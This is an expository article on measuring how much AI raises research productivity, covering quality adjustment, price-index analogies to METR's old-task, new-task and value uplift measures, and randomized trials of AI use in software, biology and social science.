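# Measuring how much AI raises research productivity: quality adjustment and the division of credit between people and machines

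## What research productivity is and why counting output misleads

Research productivity is the value of the research that a person, laboratory or field produces, divided by the hours, money or computing power used. Economists have studied it for decades because long-run growth in living standards depends on new ideas. It has become a practical concern for managers and governments too, now that researchers and engineers use artificial intelligence (AI) to write code, run experiments and draft papers. Estimates of the gain from AI range from almost nothing to a factor of eight, and much of the spread comes from measuring different things under the same name.

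Research productivity is the total output of research divided by the input, with each item of output weighted by its value. This weighting, called quality adjustment, keeps ten trivial papers from counting as much as ten good ones.

The inputs to research also need careful measurement. A laboratory that halves its researchers' hours but triples its computing bill may get less for its money than before. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research group that splits a fixed budget between people and machines, and works out how much progress each dollar buys. The machines include AI systems, microscopes and particle accelerators. Progress is whatever the group is after, such as longer lives or a better industrial process, and putting a dollar value on it turns progress per dollar into a rate of return.

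### From inputs to outcomes

Research turns spending into value in four stages. The inputs are hours of work, spending on AI and computing power. They support activity, such as writing code and running experiments. This activity produces outputs, which are papers, software and trained AI models. The outcomes are what people learn from the outputs and how they use them.

A gain at one stage of research can shrink before it reaches the next. For example, writing software faster changes nothing if nobody runs it. In Jones's model, a small improvement in machines speeds up progress only in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If that share is 20%, machines that become 10% better at their tasks speed up progress by about 2%, because people do the remaining tasks no faster than before.

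Most of the data come from near the start of the chain. The best recent evidence comes from software and AI research, which often refers to coding agents and pull requests. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a developer's description of a task, then writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code. Colleagues or automated checks review it, and someone merges it if it passes.

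Platforms such as GitHub log every pull request, so researchers can count them easily. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses two main measures: the share of pull requests merged within seven days, and the number merged within that time per developer per week. It also tracks whether a later pull request undoes the change within 30 days. These measures show that colleagues accepted a change and left it in place, but a corrected typo and a new scientific method each count as one pull request.

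Lines of code are an even worse measure of value. Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose by half in a year while the code in each change more than doubled, which implies over three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for most of the growth. Human reviewers could not keep up, and the company built a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. These figures, like the eightfold rise in code at the AI company Anthropic, measure activity rather than value. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that pull requests rose at a company with a target of doubling output, but had no way to measure how much useful work the added lines did.

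Academic studies show the same tendency. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 distinct measures of productivity or related concepts. A typical study used about five. Time was the most common category, while effects on the organization, such as impact on the company, had just two distinct measures. Three quarters of the studies observed people on a single occasion, so they could not capture later outcomes. For AI research itself, the main data are capability benchmarks, which are sets of test problems for AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmark scores may not reflect what happens in a working laboratory. They want companies to record how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided among activities, and what share of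 research spending goes to computing. Those records would improve the data on research inputs, which are the easiest data to collect.

A count can be exact and still mislead. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues distinguish a construct, the abstract property of interest, from an indicator, an observable sign of it, and from a metric, the repeatable calculation that puts a number on the sign. The number of stars users give a project on GitHub is a good metric, but counting stars cannot show whether they indicate scientific impact. Concern about counting is older than AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, one of several statements that urge institutions to judge the content of research instead of counting papers, and adds that metrics change behavior in ways their designers did not intend. AI makes the problem worse in one respect,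 because a count that tracked value tolerably well when every paper took months of labor may stop doing so once an extra paper takes little labor.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory adopts AI tools and we compare the year before with the year after. We set the value of a typical paper from the earlier year at 1.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 20 | +100% |
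| Average value per paper | 1 | 0.7 | −30% |
| Quality-adjusted output | 10 | 14 | +40% |
| Hours worked | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Quality-adjusted output per 1,000 hours | 10 | 12.7 | +27% |

The laboratory's paper count doubled, but its productivity per hour rose by only about 25%. If its ten best papers are as good as those of the year before, the ten extra ones are worth only 0.4 of a paper each.

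The result also depends on a weight that nobody can observe directly. If the average value had fallen to 0.55 instead of 0.7, there would have been no gain per hour. The 27% also leaves out the cost of the AI. At $100 an hour, the laboratory spent $100,000 on labor in the first year and $110,000 in the second, so an AI bill of $30,000 would return value per dollar to its first-year level.

### How economists adjusted for quality

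Government statisticians had the same difficulty with computers. They measure growth in real output by dividing spending by a price index. Wasshausen and Moulton explain in *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP* that until 1985 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis had no acceptable price index for computers and used one fixed at 1 for every year. A dollar spent on a computer in 1984 therefore counted as the same quantity of computer as a dollar spent in 1972.

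The bureau then worked with IBM on a hedonic index, which uses regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a product adds to its price. In Wasshausen and Moulton's illustration, a $1,200 laptop replaces a $1,000 model and has a processor that runs 100 megahertz faster. If the regression estimates that each megahertz adds $3.50 to the price, the faster processor accounts for $350 of the new price, and the comparable price is $850. Although the sticker price rose by 20%, the quality-adjusted price fell by 15%. From 2001 to 2005, the average price of personal computers fell by 4.9% a year without the adjustment and 16.4% with it.

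This method assumes that the listed characteristics capture what matters about the product, and that market prices reflect what each one is worth. Research seldom has a market price. The closest case in the national accounts is probably custom software, where each project is unique and has no earlier version to compare it with, so the bureau fell back on an index based mainly on costs, which assumed roughly zero productivity growth. Valuing research by what it cost to produce would likewise assume a rate of productivity growth instead of measuring it.

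Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, compared two ways of counting patents on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce cross-sectional images of the body. The study covered all 456 US patents in the field from its start in 1971 to 1986. One measure was a simple yearly count, and the other was a weighted count that gave each patent one point plus one for every later CT patent that cited it. Trajtenberg compared both with a separate estimate of how much buyers gained from each year's improvements, based on the prices, features and hospital purchases of scanners.

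Simple counts were almost unrelated to that value. For patents held by scanner manufacturers, with a three-month lag, the correlations were −0.08 and 0.13 on two versions of the value measure, compared with 0.69 and 0.76 for the weighted count. The simple count was instead correlated with spending on research and development (R&D), at up to 0.93, so it measured the firms' effort. Inventors applied for 21 of the patents in 1974, when the year's improvements were worth about $6.9 billion in 1982 dollars, and for 115 in 1977, when they were worth about $1 billion. Trajtenberg likened patents to the working papers of an economics department, which come out roughly in proportion to the number of staff.

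Nearly half of the CT scanner patents received no citations, while the founding one received 72. In *Market Value and Patent Citations*, Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg studied more than 4,800 US manufacturing firms and found that citation-weighted patents tracked the firms' market value better than plain counts did, mainly because investors placed a high value on firms with very highly cited patents. According to the IESE business school article *Many of the patents companies file are useless* (2026), worldwide patent filings reached a record 3.7 million in 2024, and most patents score poorly on both citations and stock-market value.

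Citation weights assume that people cite the work they build on, and Trajtenberg's basic version also assumes that one citation is worth as much as one more patent. In the scanner data, the fit improved when the weights rose faster than the number of citations, which suggests that the second assumption is wrong. That test used ten yearly observations from one field. The most awkward limitation for judging AI is that citations take years to accumulate, so they cannot yet be used to weigh work done with the newest tools.

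*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures the end results of research instead of counting papers or patents. It divides the growth rate of some measure of progress by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, chip density kept growing by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Crop yields similarly grew by a steady 1.5% a year while research effort rose between six- and 24-fold.

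This measure is strict because it counts researchers as equally productive only if they deliver the same percentage gain every year. Going from one billion transistors to two billion therefore counts as the same achievement as going from 2,000 to 4,000. Equitable Growth's short commentary *Should-Read* questioned why that should be the benchmark.

The larger problem is that the measure covers the whole chain in one step, so it assumes that a given growth in ideas always brings the same growth in output. For example, better seeds do not raise yields if farmers don't plant them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, examined the steps separately, using records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, and so did "breakthrough" patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later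 ones. Firms whose patents grew faster also continued to see faster growth in sales per worker, but the growth that patents do not account for declined.

Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, so the decline could still be in unpatented research. Their results also depend on which firms are sampled and how patents are weighted. Among publicly traded firms alone, the unweighted number of patents per research dollar fell, while the quality-adjusted measures rose. The same research effort can therefore look more or less productive depending on which stage of the chain is measured, and AI does not remove that difficulty.

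### Worth, credit and the counterfactual

To assess any claim that AI has raised research output, we need to know what the output is worth and who produced it. Quality adjustment addresses the first question. Attribution addresses the second by dividing credit for a joint result among people, AI systems and computing power. Attribution mattered little when researchers' machines were instruments such as microscopes. It is harder when a coding agent does work that a person would otherwise have done, while people choose the problem, steer the agent and check its work.

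Both questions need a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have been produced without the AI or without the person. In the example above, comparing the two years assumes that nothing else changed. Suppose the laboratory also got a better instrument and would have written 12 papers of full value in the second year without AI. In that case AI raised quality-adjusted output by 17%, from 12 to 14, and the 40% in the table overstates its effect. The value of a single paper also depends on a counterfactual. If a rival group would have published the same finding a month later, the paper added little to knowledge, however good it is.

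This laboratory would lose 2 of its 14 units of value without the AI, and all 14 without the people if the AI cannot choose problems unaided. These losses add up to 16, more than the laboratory produced, so they cannot both be shares of the credit.

Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, so Chan and colleagues propose approximating it by giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI systems alone, and people working with AI. The choice of tasks matters a lot, because people with AI take on work they would never have attempted without it. The gain from AI also has at least three definitions, depending on how one treats this change in tasks.

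## Three ways to define the gain from AI

AI speeds up some tasks far more than others, and people respond by changing what they do. An engineer who can finish a pull request in half the time will usually write more of them. The gain from AI therefore depends on which tasks we time: the old tasks, which a person did on a typical day before AI, or the new tasks, which the same person chooses now that AI is available. METR, a research organization that studies the capabilities of AI systems, defines three measures of this gain, or "uplift":

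- Old-task uplift is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- New-task uplift is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Value uplift is the value of what a person produces with AI, divided by the value of what that person would produce without it, choosing tasks freely in both cases.

Employers and research funders mostly want to know value uplift, which is the hardest of the three to observe. Measuring the other two, old-task uplift and new-task uplift, requires only data on hours. METR shows that under certain conditions value uplift is at least as large as old-task uplift and no larger than new-task uplift.

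### An engineer's day

METR's example is a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. METR defines the value of a day's work as the square root of the product of the two counts. Under that formula, doubling both counts doubles the value, and an even split of the day is always best. So the engineer spends four hours on each kind of work with or without AI, and the day's output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests.

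| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 hours | 6 hours | +33% |
| Value of the day's work | 4 | 5.66 | +41% |
| Time for the new tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 hours | 8 hours | +50% |

Value cannot rise by less than 33%, because the engineer could keep the old mix. The old tasks now take six hours, so a full day would yield a third more of each, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 5.33. The engineer instead chose four documents and eight pull requests, worth 5.66. Someone who chooses well changes the mix only if the new one is worth at least as much, so the old-task uplift is the least that value can rise.

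The ceiling comes from the time the new tasks would take without AI, which is 12 hours. In eight hours without AI, the engineer could finish two-thirds of them, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 3.77. Before AI, the engineer could have chosen that mix but instead did four of each, worth 4. The old day was therefore worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, so the new day is worth at most 1.5 times the old.

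The gap between the floor and the ceiling widens as AI gets faster. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer again splits the day evenly between documents and pull requests, and goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. With AI, the old tasks take 4.8 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 67%. Without AI, the new tasks would have taken 24 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 200%. Value rises by 124%, which is between the two.

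With a hundredfold speedup on pull requests, the same formula gives an old-task uplift of just under 2, a value uplift of 10 and a new-task uplift of about 50. Old-task uplift can never pass 2 here, because documents took up half of the old day and still take just as long.

### The link to price indexes

Economists worked out this ordering a century ago for the cost of living. In the analogy, the hours a task takes are its price, the number of tasks completed is the quantity bought, and the working day is the budget. When some prices fall, shoppers buy more of the cheaper goods. The National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002) distinguishes indexes that price a fixed basket from cost-of-living indexes, which allow for that substitution.

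A Laspeyres index is the cost of the old basket at new prices divided by its cost at old prices. For the engineer with the twofold speedup, that is 6/8, or 0.75. A Paasche index uses the new basket instead, which gives 8/12, or 0.67. In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs defined a "true" index as the least a household must spend to reach a given standard of living at new prices, divided by the least it must spend to reach the same standard at old prices. For the engineer, this is 0.71.

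Diewert (2021) gives the proof in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*. Buying the old basket keeps a buyer as well off as before, but it may not be the cheapest way to do so after prices change, so the Laspeyres index is normally too high. The same reasoning applied to the new basket shows that the Paasche index is normally too low. Each uplift is 1 divided by its matching index, so old-task uplift, which matches the Laspeyres index, is the smallest.

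Statisticians often use the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. Diewert shows that it exactly equals the true index for a family of value formulas that includes METR's square root. The square root of 1.33 times 1.5 is indeed 1.41, and the square root of 1.67 times 3 is 2.24. With a different formula, the Fisher index is only an approximation. That matters little when the range runs from 33% to 50%, but when it runs from 67% to 200%, the answer depends largely on the choice of formula.

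### Cadillac tasks

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) explains the gap with a demand curve, which here plots how many pull requests the engineer would write against how long each one takes. When each took an hour, the engineer stopped at four, so a fifth one was worth no more than an hour of other work. When each took half an hour, the engineer wrote eight, so the extra four were worth at least half an hour apiece. Subtracting the half hour spent on each leaves a gain of between zero and half an hour per extra pull request. Old-task uplift counts that gain as zero, and new-task uplift counts it as the full half hour.

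Time saved can overstate the gain from AI without limit for work that nobody would have done by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick, and which adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Either Cunningham or Whitfill (they don't say which) began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once it could produce a working app from a single request. Each app would once have taken months and now took minutes. But he had written almost no such software before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the effort of writing them by hand. Kwa (2026) gives examples from work at METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

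A few hours of such work can greatly raise an average. METR (2026), which reports on a survey that asked about speed and value separately, gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't help with the academic's other work, new-task uplift for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, while old-task uplift is 1. Value uplift is barely above 1 unless the website is valuable.

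Work that people would not have done without AI appears to be common. In a survey by Anthropic (2025), 132 engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's AI model, would not have happened without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory work. METR (2026) looked at eight pull requests by one of its staff, who would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 would have accounted for about 47% of the time needed to do all eight by hand.

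Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a much larger example. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors a thousandfold. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise".

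Without AI, the fixes would have taken an engineer four years. If Anthropic chose sensibly, they were worth less than that much work, because the company could have assigned someone to make them and had not. They were presumably worth more than the engineer's time and the computing power that went into them. For example, if supervising Claude took a week, new-task uplift would be about 200, and the fixes could be worth anywhere from a week to four years of an engineer's work.

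We would need to know how often requests were failing to narrow that range. A thousandfold cut in errors matters a great deal if one request in 50 was failing, but hardly at all if it was one in ten million. A person would probably also have fixed the worst bugs first and stopped early, getting much of the benefit in far less than four years.

New products have no earlier price to compare with, so price statisticians use what Diewert describes as the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product. For the bug fixes, this would be the least human time that would have made Anthropic decide against the job. If that was three months, the fixes were worth three months of an engineer's time, however long a person would really have taken.

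Kwa uses similar reasoning to set a lower bound on the value of barely useful code. Most METR staff get a speedup of less than 25 times on such code, so an hour they spend on it replaces less than 25 hours of work by hand. Since they prefer that hour to an hour of ordinary coding, each hour of work replaced must be worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour. The bound is weak, but it shows that the extra code has some value, provided that people choose their tasks sensibly.

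The measure a study captures depends on which list of tasks it uses. Logs of AI use contain only the new tasks that people gave to the AI. METR suspects that survey respondents who report how much faster they work are also thinking of their new tasks. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to avoid this by asking employees about the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless, a question that comes closer to measuring old-task uplift. METR thinks the tasks in its own experiments fall between the old list and the new one.

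### When the ordering fails

METR's ordering assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. Diewert concedes that households don't optimize this precisely, but defends the approach because they do buy more of what gets cheaper. This defense is weaker for AI because, while shoppers can see prices, people can't look up how long a task would have taken without AI.

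People may also be maximizing something other than output. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that generative AI cut working time by 3.8%. The correlation between time saved and changes in output was close to zero, because workers took most of the saved time as leisure on the job. That may be a good choice for the workers, but for an employer, the old tasks take less time while output hardly changes, so value uplift falls below its supposed floor. Kwa suggests that people may also write more code with AI than the research needs because it is fun.

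Mistaken beliefs about AI can change the order of the three measures. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Suppose AI lengthens a pull request from an hour to 1.25 hours, but our engineer believes it helps and moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. The old tasks would now take nine hours, an uplift of −11%. The engineer instead produces two documents and 4.8 pull requests, which would have taken 6.8 hours without AI, so new-task uplift is −15%. Value falls by 23%, a larger drop than in either time measure. METR adds that people sometimes use AI now to be good at it later, which is another reason today's choices may not reflect today's value.

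Cunningham and Whitfill also assume in their proof that doubling every task doubles the value. Research often has diminishing returns, since we usually learn less from a tenth experiment on a question than from the first. If doubling both kinds of work raised the engineer's value by only 41%, the twofold speedup on pull requests would raise it by 19%, well under the old-task figure of 33%. We can avoid this problem by stating value uplift as the extra time the engineer would need without AI to produce equally valuable work, which is still 41%.

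### Quality within a task

So far we have assumed that a pull request is worth the same whether or not AI helped to write it. If the quality changes, we can adjust the time it takes. Suppose a pull request written with AI takes half an hour but is worth 80% of one written by hand. The engineer then needs 0.625 hours for each pull request of the old standard, and the three measures fall from 33%, 41% and 50% to 23%, 26% and 30%. If it were worth half as much as one written by hand, there would be no gain. When AI improves the work, the same adjustment raises all three measures.

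Kwa makes the same correction for lines of code, since AI may use more lines than a person for the same job. The method counts five pull requests at 80% of the old value as equal to four at full value. That may be fair for minor fixes, but five nearly correct proofs aren't worth as much as four correct ones.

A shift toward easier work within one category can look like a gain in speed even if the quality of each piece stays the same. If AI leads people to write a larger share of minor pull requests, the average one takes less time but is also less valuable. METR raises this objection to Anthropic's estimate of economy-wide gains, which is based on chatbot conversations. Finer categories would help, but METR points out that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks, so two researchers could study the same working day and measure different uplifts.

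## Randomized experiments with and without AI

Nobody can do the same task twice, once with AI and once without, and come to it fresh both times, so randomized experiments compare groups of tasks instead. Researchers ask people to list their upcoming tasks, then flip a coin for each one to decide whether AI is allowed. Because the assignment doesn't depend on how hard a task is or how much AI would help with it, the two groups are alike on average. The time people spend on the tasks without AI is therefore an estimate of how long the other tasks would have taken without it, which is the counterfactual we need.

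An experiment that randomly allows or forbids AI on each task has to define the tasks before assigning them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, note that earlier studies of real programming work found output gains of 14% to 51% but measured output in lines of code, code changes or pull requests. Developers can increase all three by writing wordier code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. The time a task takes is harder to distort if developers commit to the task before they know whether they can use AI on it.

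### METR's first trial

Becker and colleagues ran their trial for METR between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, but they were free not to use AI.

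Participants completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The raw averages differed by more than that, at 34%, because chance had put somewhat harder tasks in the AI group. A coin flip balances the groups only on average, and 246 flips leave room for bad luck. METR corrected for this with a regression:

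log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if METR allowed AI on the task and 0 if not. The coefficient β measures how time differs between tasks with and without AI allowed when the developers expected them to take equally long. A value of about 0.17 corresponds to 19% more time when AI is allowed. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the result could not influence the forecasts.

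METR also checked hand-labeled screen recordings to see whether the developers followed the rules. In these recordings, the developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks that allowed it, and used AI on three of the 54 tasks that prohibited it. The developers reported their own working times, but the slowdown was nearly the same when calculated from the lengths of the recordings. The small sample of 16 developers is a bigger source of uncertainty. The lower end of the interval around the estimated slowdown was already close to zero, and the interval widened somewhat when METR accounted for random variation in which developers took part.

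METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, so AI could add little to their knowledge, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had done before. Their projects were large and complex. The projects also had many unwritten conventions that were not available to the AI. The AI was unreliable: the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Finally, the developers expected AI to help more than it did.

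These results describe early-2025 tools in a setting that suited people unusually well. They are now mainly of historical interest as an estimate of what AI does for programmers, but the gap they found between AI's believed and measured effects still matters.

### Perceived and measured speed

METR asked the developers before the trial how much AI would change their working time, and asked them afterward how much it had. It also paid 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

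| | Change in task time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a gap of 43 percentage points between the developers' forecast and the result, and estimates that tasks took about 56% longer than the developers had expected.

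The developers were fairly good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks took, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they never got to observe.

Some developers told METR that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have mistaken ease for speed, or they may have simply valued the ease. The mistaken belief that AI made them faster also helps to explain how permission to use it could slow developers down. Someone who knew exactly when AI helped would use it only then, and would never be slower for having the choice.

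### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

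Both estimates suggest a gain in speed, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

Its main concern is selection. A growing share of developers would not agree to do half their work without AI, so the trial left out the people who expected AI to help them most. One developer from the first trial told METR "I'm torn", because they wanted to help but also liked using AI.

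Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours either way, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured effect is zero.

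Whether leaving out the tenth task biases the trial depends on which uplift we want to measure. If the developer would have spent 20 hours on it before AI existed, leaving it out understates old-task uplift. If nobody would have done it by hand, it belongs only on the new list, and leaving it out understates new-task uplift but doesn't affect old-task uplift. METR's developers also said they chose different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, so both cases probably occurred.

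Lower pay made the selection worse. METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept slower work without AI. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals, but the pay cut still makes the two trials harder to compare. The 16 developers in the first trial were an estimated 19% slower with AI, while the ten who returned for the second, at a third of the pay, were an estimated 18% faster. We can't attribute all of that change to better AI.

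Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned that they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they completed without AI were easier than those they completed with it, which made AI look slower by comparison. The first trial had a little of this problem, but METR found a 21% slowdown among the developers who finished all their assigned tasks, close to the main estimate.

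Finally, recorded task times became unreliable because developers with agents often start one task and turn to another while the agent works. If someone runs two tasks side by side and finishes both in 75 minutes, recording 75 minutes for each gives a total of 150, twice the time the person spent. Developers told METR that they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken. METR judged this problem and the unfinished tasks less serious than the refusals and the withheld tasks.

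### How much the effect varied

If AI helps much more with some tasks than with others, the missing tasks could matter a lot. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for such differences in METR's published data. AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help more, even though the first trial had shown that they could misjudge its overall effect.

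A separate model let the effect differ between developers and gave a 25% cut for the developer who gained most. TFD then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, gave no confidence intervals, and described the 20% as an exercise rather than a best guess. The 20% is not an upper limit either. One developer avoided submitting a task that would have taken two hours with AI instead of 20, a 90% reduction that is far outside TFD's estimates. Reanalyzing the data cannot recover such tasks, because developers never submitted them.

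### Quality in the two conditions

Even a perfect measure of time would have missed part of the effect, because two versions of a task count as equal in the data even when one is worth more. Some developers in the second trial said that the quality of their work on a given task depended on whether they had AI. The code, the number of tests and the amount of documentation could all differ.

When effects are this small, modest differences in quality can change the answer. The new developers' 4% saving in time is no gain if their work was also worth 4% less. METR does not report whether quality was more often better or worse with AI, so we don't know whether adjusting for quality would raise or lower the estimates.

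The first trial had a partial safeguard, because other developers on these projects usually review code strictly before they merge it. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes revising work done with AI and nine minutes revising work done without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But review sets a minimum standard and doesn't measure how far the work exceeds it. One developer said he would have put less effort into a project's tooling without AI, and AI-assisted tasks produced more lines of code relative to the time they were expected to take, though that difference could also be chance. Developers who thought AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, which is some evidence that extra work didn't cause the slowdown.

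Automated tests would not have solved the problem. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes running an AI agent alone on a few of the trial's tasks. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. A better remedy is blind grading, in which judges score finished work without knowing whether its author had AI.

### Research outside software

Randomized trials with blind grading are rare in other kinds of research, and the best example tested beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, most of them steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.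 Assessors judged success against set criteria without knowing who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. A larger share of people with AI grew living cells in the laboratory, 68.8% against 55.3%, but that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate loss and more than a doubling.

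AI looks somewhat better when partial progress is counted. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells tended to do so sooner. In another task, people with AI placed their first orders sooner, but they did not order the right materials more often because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. Their faster start did not improve the final result.

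Beliefs about AI also changed in a different direction from those of METR's developers. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Experience can evidently correct expectations in some settings, perhaps because a failed laboratory procedure is harder to overlook than an hour lost on a programming task.

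Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial with working researchers instead of beginners. In March 2026 Anthropic recruited quantitative social scientists who did not regularly use coding agents, and gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code. Another 560 formed the control group, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026). After six months, the group with free access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They had submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers, with an interval from −6.4% to +14.5%.

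The trial found no clear gain in papers, but it can't rule out one as large as the gain in projects. Six months is also too short for many projects to become papers. To measure quality, Anthropic had its own Claude Opus 5.5 model grade the papers on six dimensions, and the two groups scored about the same. This is weaker evidence than blind grading by experts, because an AI grader may miss the same flaws as the AI tools that helped write the papers.

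The control group could also use AI, so the experiment compared more AI use with less. Of the researchers with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the controls. Leiphone's *Anthropic 最新研究* reports that free access raised use of Claude Code by about 0.9 hours a day. Anthropic divided the extra projects by the extra hours of use and estimated that about three more hours a day would lead to one more project in six months. This calculation assumes that free access affected projects only through Claude Code use, and that the third hour is as productive as the first.

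It is uncertain why more projects did not lead to clearly more papers, but the researchers' answers may help explain it. Of those with free access, 55% said that the agent made work faster or coding easier, while only 6% said that it gave them more time to think or write.

Anthropic also followed 248 researchers who already used coding agents. Faisal reports that they started 24% more projects than the controls, posted 27% more papers, and scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on quality. Because these researchers were not randomly assigned to use agents, the differences may partly reflect selection, since people who take up new tools early may already be more productive. The randomized groups excluded them, so the main results apply only to people who had been slower to adopt agents.

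*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI feedback on scientific writing by randomizing papers instead of people. In 2024, the researchers emailed authors AI-written feedback on about half of 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). Authors who received feedback posted 12.55% more revised versions in the following month. Few authors revise a paper in any given month, so this came to only one extra revision for every 200 papers. The result shows that feedback led authors to revise more often, but not that it made their papers better, because nobody graded the revised papers blind. The control group received no email, so a reminder with no useful advice might also have prompted some of the revisions.

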